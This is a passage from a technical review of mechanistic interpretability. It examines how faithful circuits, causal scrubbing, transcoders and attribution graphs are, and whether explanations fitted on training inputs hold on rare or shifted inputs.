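When the best of ten circuits is chosen by the same score being reported, the winner may just be a lucky match. Wu and Barez have some evidence against this. The best of ten random circuits scored near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections. They also compared seven circuits of 500 connections each for one indirect-object prompt and found 66 connections in all seven, whereas random selection would almost never produce even one shared by all seven. But an NDF of 0.6 still leaves a large gap, since on average the circuit deviates from the model by about 40% of the difference that the question itself makes.

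What counts as the behaviour depends on the contrast between the original and altered prompts. Wu and Barez replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and kept the answer options, so their circuits contain connections that relate the question to the options. An earlier benchmark instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers, and circuits found that way mostly match labels.

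Wu and Barez also tested the complement of each circuit, meaning all the connections the circuit leaves out. If the circuit contains what the model needs, the complement should fail. The complement of a 5,000-connection circuit contains 98.7% of the network, yet the complements scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on the exam questions, about the same as random circuits. Wu and Barez take this as evidence that the circuits are necessary for the answers.

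This makes it unlikely that the omitted connections contain a second copy of the mechanism that could produce the same answer on its own. However, the complements of unfaithful circuits also scored poorly, so a low score can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. It also doesn't show what the omitted connections would do on a different prompt. In the toy model, the complement of "A + B" is the rare term 10·(C and D), which returns 0 on 999,999 inputs in a million. This term would score poorly in a complement test on ordinary inputs because it reproduces none of the behaviour there, and the low score would count in the explanation's favour.

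### Testing what the parts compute

An ordinary circuit test shows which parts of the network are enough to produce a behaviour, but doesn't check what those parts compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter test that checks both.

In the earlier chatbot example, suppose a researcher thinks one part of the network detects whether a request mentions a weapon, another detects whether it asks for instructions, and nothing else affects the refusal score. Then the first part's activations on a request about rifles should be interchangeable with its activations on any other request that mentions a weapon, such as one about medieval swords, and the second part's should be interchangeable between any two requests for instructions. All other activations can come from random requests. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps at once, then repeats the process for whatever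 each part depends on, back to the input. If the first part actually responds to the purpose of the request, the swaps will change the refusal score and the explanation will score lower.

Redwood Research first tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The explanation says that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that there are equally many opening and closing brackets and that the sequence starts with an opening one, while the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance when it included further claims about how the first two heads do this, 84% when it included claims about the third head instead, and 72% when it included both. Testing the version with both sets of claims involved combining activations from up to 51 different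 inputs in a single run.

The other test concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", induction heads help the model predict "B". In the standard account, one head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head attends to a word marked with the current one. This explanation recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. The researchers then let the later head compare three consecutive words instead of one, allowed information to travel by additional routes, and treated three heads that attend to repeated words as a special case. The revised explanation recovered 86%. Much of the missing performance had therefore come from mechanisms the researchers could find and describe.

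But causal scrubbing can't reveal a mechanism that the data almost never activate. In the toy model, its random swaps would change the rare term only about twice in a million runs, so the explanation "A + B" would get a nearly perfect score. Redwood Research also notes that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and that it can only swap in activations from inputs in the dataset. For example, only one text on the web may have a particular first name and surname in particular positions, which leaves no matching activations to swap in.

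An explanation can also score too high on the test. A network may use a rule of thumb together with another mechanism that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On prompts where the rule does apply, the suppressing mechanism only hurts performance, so an explanation that omits it appears to perform better. Redwood Research gives the opposing heads in the indirect-object circuit as an example. Such an omission doesn't reduce the score in training, and it matters most on the inputs where the rule of thumb is wrong.

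One author later commented that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They would have taken a score of 95% to mean that the explanation was basically correct, but it was unclear whether much lower scores meant "mostly right" or "basically wrong". In another comment, an author said that the negative results had helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything outside toy models. However, a commenter who ran similar tests on toy networks for modular arithmetic reported that the published explanations held up quite well.

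### Learned features and error terms

Heads and MLPs are large parts that do many unrelated jobs, and even single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore try to learn units that each represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

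In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to study language models at the AI company Anthropic. Each transcoder feature reads the running total at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained up to 10 million features for an experimental 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. About a hundred features are active at each word.

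Swapping the features in for the MLPs produces a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which removed the easiest cases. Larger collections of features matched the original more often, but small errors in one layer can grow as later layers build on them. So when Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they add an error term to each MLP's output to make up the difference. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on every other, at the original model's values.

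With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would produce it even if the features were poor. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the completion "DAG". Error terms appear as nodes with arrows leading out but none leading in, so they show that something outside the features affected the output but not what caused it. They must be recalculated for every new prompt.

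Besides the error terms, the graph leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why "National" seems to have little influence on the acronym. They also prune the graph, since a full one can have millions of connections. Their usual settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour but often still has hundreds of nodes. To check a graph, they perturb features in the original model and see whether the effects agree with it. The effects generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

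The training objective influences which features are missing in the first place. Ameisen and colleagues minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for each active feature. Consider a feature that is active on a fraction p of inputs and then contributes an amount d to the reconstruction. If its contribution doesn't overlap with those of other features, including it reduces the training objective by roughly

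p · [d² − λ·tanh(c·d)]

where λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. If d is small enough, the bracket is negative and the feature isn't worth including however often it is active. If d is large, the feature is worth having at any frequency, but the number of features is limited, so the rarest ones lose out. Leaving the penalty aside, the saving is pd², the same trade-off between strength and frequency as in the variance of a rare mechanism, so a strong feature that is rare enough loses its place to a weaker but more common one. The error terms can therefore contain both effects that are common but weak and effects that are strong but rare.

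### What is in the leftover?

The behaviour that the chosen mechanisms don't explain could plausibly come from errors introduced by the method, many small mechanisms, or a few specific mechanisms that rarely act. There is evidence for all three, but it is stronger for some than for others.

The clearest evidence is that errors of method explain some of what circuits appear to leave out. If a circuit scores 87% on one test and over 100% on another, the amount of behaviour it appears to miss depends on the test. Automatic searches seemed to miss connections in the tiny transformers until Miller and colleagues matched the ablations. Wu and Barez needed 5,000 connections where the standard search needed 200,000, so the difference mostly reflected poor selection rather than a mechanism spread over half the network. Barez and colleagues also list several problems with learned features, including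 duplicates and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

Wu and Barez criticise learned features on similar grounds. A replacement model only imitates the original, so its errors may not correspond to any mechanism in the original. They prefer to find the circuit in the model itself and use sparse autoencoders, if at all, to label its parts afterwards. In one such experiment, they took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred one gender and switched off the gender-related features they found in a circuit. With the most faithful of ten circuits for each prompt, the bias fell by an average of 0.063 from 0.542, and with the least faithful by 0.011. More faithful circuits evidently led to more relevant features, but even the most faithful left nearly 90% of the bias. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining bias was in gender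 features they had missed, in features with other labels, or in the autoencoder's errors.

Many small mechanisms would explain why scores tend to rise slowly as explanations grow. If pruning an attribution graph from 1,000 nodes to 100 loses 20% of the behaviour it explained, each of the 900 discarded nodes accounts for about 0.02% of that behaviour on average, compared with 0.8% for each remaining node. Even within the indirect-object circuit, some heads contribute only about 1% of the model's margin, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. These results don't prove that the omitted part consists of many tiny effects, since an average of 0.02% per node could also come from a few nodes with larger effects and hundreds with none.

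The backup name movers are the best example of specific mechanisms in the leftover. They are identifiable heads with a recognisable job, and they contribute little until other heads fail. The extra routes that Redwood Research found for induction are also specific, although nothing suggests that they are rare. The worry about distribution shift is that an unusual input will activate something in an undamaged model, and neither case shows this. Wang and colleagues brought out the backups by damaging the model. An input that prevents the usual heads from working could have the same effect as removing them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

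If a circuit omits a mechanism that responds to a rare input, its error should be almost zero on most inputs and very large on a few. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, which could reveal this pattern. The extreme percentages they found are weak evidence of it, because a percentage can become enormous when the model's own margin on a prompt is close to zero, even if the circuit's error is ordinary.

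Sampling also favours common effects, since even 10,000 random inputs would have a 99% chance of missing the toy model's rare combination. The unexplained share in published scores therefore comes almost entirely from common effects, even if the model also has rare ones.

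## Do explanations fitted to training inputs hold on other inputs?

The direct test of an explanation is to fit it to one set of inputs and score it on another. The new inputs may be unlike anything in the model's own training data, or they may be inputs that the researchers left out when they built the explanation. In the second case, the model may handle the new inputs with mechanisms it uses often, but the explanation can still miss those mechanisms because the model didn't need them for any of the inputs used to build it.

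### Simplified models on harder inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on two-layer transformers trained on correctly nested sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict which bracket closes next, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained models appeared to do this by computing each position's nesting depth in the first layer, then using that depth in the second layer's attention head to find the right bracket.

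An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and a list called a key for each position it can draw on. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's queries and keys using a sample of 1,000 training sequences. One method used singular value decomposition to keep only the directions along which the queries and keys vary most. Another sorted them into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. They also tried a simplification that needs no data, which gives all of the head's attention to the best match.

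They compared the simplified models with the originals on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, on new patterns, and on sequences with deeper nesting than any in training. The originals were nearly perfect on the new patterns and about 75% accurate on the deeper sequences.

A simplified model that kept only four directions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were nearly all correct, so anyone relying on it would have predicted failures that the original doesn't have. A version with eight directions did badly at bracket depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded, which hints at what the simplification leaves out. The simplified queries and keys capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. That may be enough for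 ordinary sequences, but the original relies on finer distinctions to generalise.

Making the head attend only to its best match produced the opposite error. This version agreed with the original on both familiar and new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on the deeper sequences. At great depths, the original gives more of its attention to other brackets, even when the right one still gets the largest share, and this seems to cause mistakes. By removing that stray attention, the simplification omits a source of error that hardly matters in training, and so overestimates how well the model will generalise.

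Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original model got right. The prediction stayed the same consistently less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It did not change more often on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

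The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. For these, simplifying one head to 16 directions reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. That head seems to be an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on the nearby text.

One possible cause is that the sample used for the simplification lacks the relevant inputs, in which case adding unusual inputs would help. But even a sample with every relevant feature might not be enough, because singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much of the variation they account for, and a feature that accounts for little of it can still be important for generalisation. Friedman and colleagues leave open how much each cause contributes. They also point to a precedent in neuroscience, where early studies of the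 retina used simple bars and grids. These could not reveal what some neurons do, because those neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background.

### Circuits on other versions of the same task

In the bracket experiments, the test inputs were new to both the model and the explanation. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) instead tested circuits on ordinary variations of a task the model can already do. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

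They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists the contents of several boxes, and the model must complete a sentence about what one of them contains. The versions differ in syntax, complexity or subject matter. For instance, one indirect-object version has three people instead of two, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

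For each version, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts and a gradient method to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections. They then tested it on 200 prompts from a related version, and compared it with the circuit found on that version:

shortfall = faithfulness of the target version's own circuit − faithfulness of the borrowed circuit

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the differences that resampling the test prompts usually produces. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points.

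| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. Changing names to letters in the indirect-object task made transfer fail in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit had a faithfulness of 0.56 on the letter prompts, and the letter circuit had 0.83. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73.

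Some failures were much larger. With eight boxes in the prompt, Qwen's circuit for questions about the last box scored 0.93 on last-box questions, while its circuit for questions about the first box scored only 0.27 on them. The last-box circuit did transfer to first-box questions. Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer fails in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. They treat only the seven cases where transfer failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

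These counts are a poor guide to the size of the errors. Every addition circuit scored at least 0.90 on every version the researchers tried it on, so the two failures there are small. More importantly, only a shortfall counts as a failure. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, which counted as a successful transfer even though the circuit exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer nearly twofold. A measure that penalised overshooting, as coverage does, would rate it very poorly. The 43 two-way successes may therefore include circuits that fit the new version badly.

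The overlap between two circuits also can't distinguish pairs that transfer both ways from pairs that transfer only one way. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the connections that two circuits share, as a proportion of all those in either one. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even two circuits found from separate halves of the same version's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58.

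Rai and colleagues blame the failures partly on the way researchers average connection scores over a dataset they have written themselves. Averaging treats every prompt as an example of the same computation, and the method always returns one circuit, so it can't reveal that the prompts use several. To demonstrate this, they mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, as good as or better than that of the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined two mechanisms, but its high faithfulness didn't show this. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding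 circuit.

A cruder gradient method didn't always produce this result. Its mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly captured one task and missed the other.

The mixtures also show roughly how common a mechanism must be for the search to find it. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found only on repeated sequences was worse than useless on indirect-object prompts. When those prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit found on the mixture was 88% as faithful on them as a circuit found on indirect-object prompts alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful. The researchers changed the proportions in steps of 10 percentage points, so they didn't test anything close to a mechanism that the model uses on one prompt in a thousand.

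Such a mechanism would be unlikely to be in the circuit. A connection that changes the output by 3 on one prompt in 1,000 has an average score of 0.003, which is lower than the score of a connection that changes it by 0.01 on every prompt. Scoring by average effect puts rare mechanisms at an even greater disadvantage than scoring by variance. If two mechanisms contribute about the same variance but one acts a hundredth as often, its average effect is only a tenth of the other's.

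Rai and colleagues' proposed solution is to cluster the prompts by which connections matter on each one, then find a circuit for each cluster. This method separated the two versions well in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly explained different versions. On the other pairs, its circuits didn't consistently show a clearer division than circuits from random groups. Clustering also needs enough examples of a mechanism to form a group.

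### Replacements with mechanisms the model lacks

A circuit consists of the model's own connections, but a transcoder only imitates part of the model and can produce the right outputs in a different way. Olah (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal Anthropic note that he described as very preliminary.

The model in his example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

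|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these features, with one for positive and one for negative values of each number. Olah then made one list, p, account for 5% of the training data. It had 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now also learned a feature for p as a whole, which made this contribution to the output:

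p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and λ and b are constants that the transcoder learns. The model processes p like any other list. But the transcoder's training penalises each active feature, and representing p takes three ordinary features or one of this new kind. The benefit of memorising p grows with how often p occurs and with the strength of the penalty.

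Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the feature correctly contributes 1 to each of the first three outputs. If the first number falls to 0.5, the feature's contribution to all three outputs falls to 0.5, although the model lowers only the first output. Other features may make up the difference, but in an explanation based on the transcoder, each of the three outputs would still depend on all three inputs.

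This failure comes from an input that is too common, unlike the earlier ones, which came from inputs that were too rare. More data in the same proportions would not remove it, because the false, memorised feature helps the transcoder do well on its training objective. Olah added an objective that compares how the model's and the transcoder's outputs change when the inputs change slightly. This removed the false feature, but some ordinary features remained a little distorted. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition probably creates many small dependencies that aren't worth reproducing.

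*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another way transcoders can go wrong. In a toy model built from logical operations, transcoders of the kind Ameisen and colleagues used for attribution graphs can turn a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step computations. This sum matches the model's behaviour but hides the intermediate steps.

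A false mechanism of this kind can still lead to a correct prediction. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product for every pair of whole numbers. The prediction is wrong only if the false mechanism and the real one give different outputs on the new input.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Some researchers have successfully predicted behaviour on unseen inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid, using only strings on which two rules agree. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The training data therefore excluded strings like "())(", which passes the counting rule but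 fails the nesting rule.

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. But on 1,000 test strings where the counting and nesting rules give different answers, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, while 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time.

Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. They looked for heads whose attention distinguishes positions where the string already has more closing brackets than opening ones from positions where it doesn't. Among the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. The method missed about a third of the models that did so, because they had no detectable head of this kind.

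A similar method worked for 79 models trained to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, and in this sentence both are "does". The researchers looked for attention heads that attend to the main clause's verb. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on sentences where the two rules disagree. Of all the models that mostly followed that rule on those sentences, 85% had such a head.

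These predictions don't depend on the heads carrying out the rule. When Li and colleagues forced the bracket models to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings would conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter. The effects on new strings were substantial. Models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with the other type followed it more often. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A quarter of the heads that belonged to the second type on familiar strings attended to the opposite set of positions on new ones.

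Eighteen of the bracket models are the closest example of a mechanism that matters little in training but determines the output elsewhere. On the new strings, they accepted almost anything that began with an opening bracket and rejected almost anything that began with a closing one. They can't have used this rule alone on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a technique that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned the counting rule. However, the researchers inferred the leftover mechanism from the models' outputs and didn't locate it in the weights.

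Language models also provide some evidence that internal mechanisms help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts. On unfamiliar inputs, features with a known causal role in producing the answer gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to cause. This result and the bracket experiments, where a head could predict a rule while working against it, can both hold because the studies predicted different things. Li and colleagues predicted which of many models would follow a rule, and a head can be a good sign of that even if it is a side effect of learning the rule. Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted which of a model's answers would be right, so it helped to know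 whether the steps behind each answer had worked.

Both studies also addressed a narrower question than what a model will do on an arbitrary new input. Li and colleagues had to distinguish two rules they had chosen in advance, and could check the connection on hundreds of models. They expect useful structure to be harder to identify outside such controlled tasks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability.

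### Predicting the effect of editing a prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellows programme tested whether interpretability tools help predict how a model's behaviour changes when its prompt changes. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and uses a language model to pick out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

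In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function that returns random numbers. It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

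Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into true-or-false claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. The false claims were plausible, because each came from an edit the investigating agent had thought worth trying. Another AI agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder with a description of each feature. The others were language models trained to describe activations or to answer questions about them.

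None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, with different settings, and after an overnight attempt to optimise the agent's instructions for each tool. The agent did use the tools. In the random-number case, a tool reported that Gemma was probably thinking of an integer between the minimum and maximum, which helped the agent predict correctly. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled out the gains.

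The tools usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely how they were related. The output of the tool that describes activations in words explicitly said that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Otherwise, the agent had to guess at causes from things that appeared together, many of which it could already see in the conversation.

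CHIVE tests tools for explaining single behaviours. Its explanations are claims about which parts of a prompt matter, and it doesn't build a set of mechanisms or measure what such a set leaves out. It also excludes methods that intervene on the model, such as patching and ablation, because an agent that could intervene might effectively run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The failure of the tools it tests therefore doesn't show that a circuit or attribution graph would also fail.

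Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and that the tools might work better on more sophisticated ones. Anthropic uses similar tools in its published evaluations of new models, where the relevant experiment is often hard to run. Karvonen and colleagues still think such tools are useful, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

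A method that used no explanation of the model's internals was more successful. It trained models on the results of CHIVE's experiments to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Their predictions improved substantially, including on prompts from a source not used in training.

### Omitted mechanisms or wrong ones

Most of the measured failures seem to come from leaving out parts of the model's computation. In the bracket and code experiments, this follows from the method, since each simplification discards part of the original computation, and restoring that part would restore the original output. A circuit that fails on another version of its task also lacks some of the model's connections. The scores well above 1 suggest that some of the missing connections suppress the correct answer, much as the opposing heads do in the indirect-object circuit. Claiming that such a circuit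 is the mechanism for the whole task is also a mistake of interpretation.

The clear examples of wrong mechanisms come from toy models of transcoders, where the researchers knew the true computation. These examples show that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models. The bracket classifiers are an intermediate case, because the researchers' description of a head's attention was correct on familiar strings but wrong on new ones.

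It is less clear that the omitted mechanisms were rare. The finer information about bracket depth may have been present throughout training but accounted for little variation. The mechanisms missing from circuits may act often on the model's training data and be absent only on the researchers' prompts. None of these studies measured how often the missing mechanism acts in training. Only the 18 bracket models that judged strings by their first symbol showed behaviour that was invisible on familiar inputs but determined the answer on others.

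The range of shifts tested is also narrow. Researchers have tried new bracket patterns, deeper nesting, other programming languages, inputs that separate two known rules, reworded tasks and small edits to real prompts. In each case, they could produce many test inputs without first finding a rare one. They did not test an explanation on a rare combination of features like the one in the earlier toy model, or on inputs found by searching for the explanation's largest error.

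Omitted and wrong mechanisms also need different remedies. If an explanation omits a mechanism, researchers can add directions, connections or features, provided their data include inputs on which the mechanism acts. If an explanation includes a mechanism the model lacks, adding parts may leave the false one in place. Researchers then need a reason other than fit to prefer one explanation to another.

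## Which explanation should be preferred when several fit the training behaviour?

Even a perfect fit to the training behaviour may give no reason to prefer one explanation over another. Suppose a model outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and two candidate mechanisms, m₁ and m₂, both match it on every training input. In training, an explanation that contains only m₁ has a coverage of 1, as does one that contains only m₂ or any weighted average of the two. If the model uses m₁, and m₂ differs from it on a fraction r of new inputs, the explanation "m₂" is wrong by 2 on each of those inputs, so its mean squared error is 4r. If the two outputs remain equally common, its coverage on new inputs is 1 − 4r, which is 0 if the mechanisms disagree on a quarter of them and −1 if they disagree on half.

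The counting and nesting rules in the bracket experiments both fit the training behaviour. More training data of the same kind would not have separated them, because the researchers had removed every string on which they differ. Interventions might have, since a network that counts brackets should respond differently to changes in its activations than one that tracks nesting. But many explanations can pass intervention tests too.

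### Many explanations of one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "a or b, but not both". Another is "a without b, or b without a". The two formulas always give the same output but have different intermediate steps.

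The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 ways that were consistent with the activations, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two XOR formulas and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if interchange interventions always had the same effect on the network and the formula. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

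The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added. The competing explanations therefore agree on the output for practically every input the network could receive, and differ only about its internal steps. The experiment shows that the usual criteria are too weak to select one explanation, but it doesn't show that the remaining explanations would make different predictions on an unusual input. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic position that accepts several explanations if each helps people predict and control the model. That position doesn't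 help someone who wants predictions about unusual inputs, because the explanations may disagree about them.

Two follow-ups to the result of Méloux and colleagues, both on larger models, reached different conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. If circuits are interchangeable on a set of inputs, choosing the wrong one does no harm on those inputs but could on others.

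In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured the same problem within small groups of neurons. The study used questions that require two steps. To reach the answer "Scar", for example, the model must first identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

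Finding a group of neurons that changes an answer therefore doesn't show that it is the only such group or that it carries the relevant information. Activations copied from an unrelated two-step question substantially lowered the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was simply disruption.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating "a circuit that reproduces the behaviour" as "the circuit that causes it". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting all the equivalent explanations instead of an arbitrary one, and choosing test queries that can distinguish between them. In the opening example, a single input on which m₁ and m₂ disagree would be enough to tell them apart, but that input is hard to find if the disagreement depends on a rare combination of features. It would help to have a reason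 to prefer one explanation before finding such an input.

### The shortest description

Simplicity is one common reason to prefer an explanation. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the bits needed to write down the explanation and the bits needed to specify the outputs given the explanation. An output to which the explanation assigns probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so a one-in-a-million output takes about 20 bits.

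Consider a mechanism that acts on one input in a million and then produces such an output. Adding it to the explanation makes the output predictable and saves about 20 bits each time. If the mechanism takes 100 bits to describe, including it shortens the total only if

inputs × frequency × bits saved > bits needed to describe the mechanism

N × 0.000001 × 20 > 100

N > 5,000,000

The break-even point is 5 million inputs, on which the mechanism would act about five times. With only a million inputs, including it would save 20 bits on average but add 100. If the mechanism acted on one input in a billion, the break-even point would be 5 billion. If it never acted in training, no amount of data would justify including it.

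Favouring short explanations removes rare mechanisms. Correctly adding a rare mechanism barely raises an explanation's coverage score, but it doesn't lower it. A description-length score penalises the addition, so it can favour an explanation that omits a mechanism the researchers already know about.

The number of bits needed to add a mechanism also depends on what else the explanation contains. If it already describes 10,000 features, specifying a pair of them takes about 26 bits, because there are about 50 million pairs. If the size of the effect takes another 10 bits, a rare combination of existing features takes 36 bits, compared with 100 for a rare mechanism with parts of its own. Two occurrences are then enough to justify including the combination.

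Preferring the simpler explanation settles the choice between m₁ and m₂, but it may select the wrong one. Counting brackets is simpler than checking how they nest, yet some of the bracket models followed the nesting rule. A description of the outputs can be short because the data are simple, even if the model's computation is complex. ARC has tried to define a good explanation in terms of the computation as well as the outputs.

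### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC's approach developed partly from the difficulty of proving things about neural networks. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses proofs that a small transformer has at least a certain accuracy. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short but useless. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure give tighter bounds for their length.

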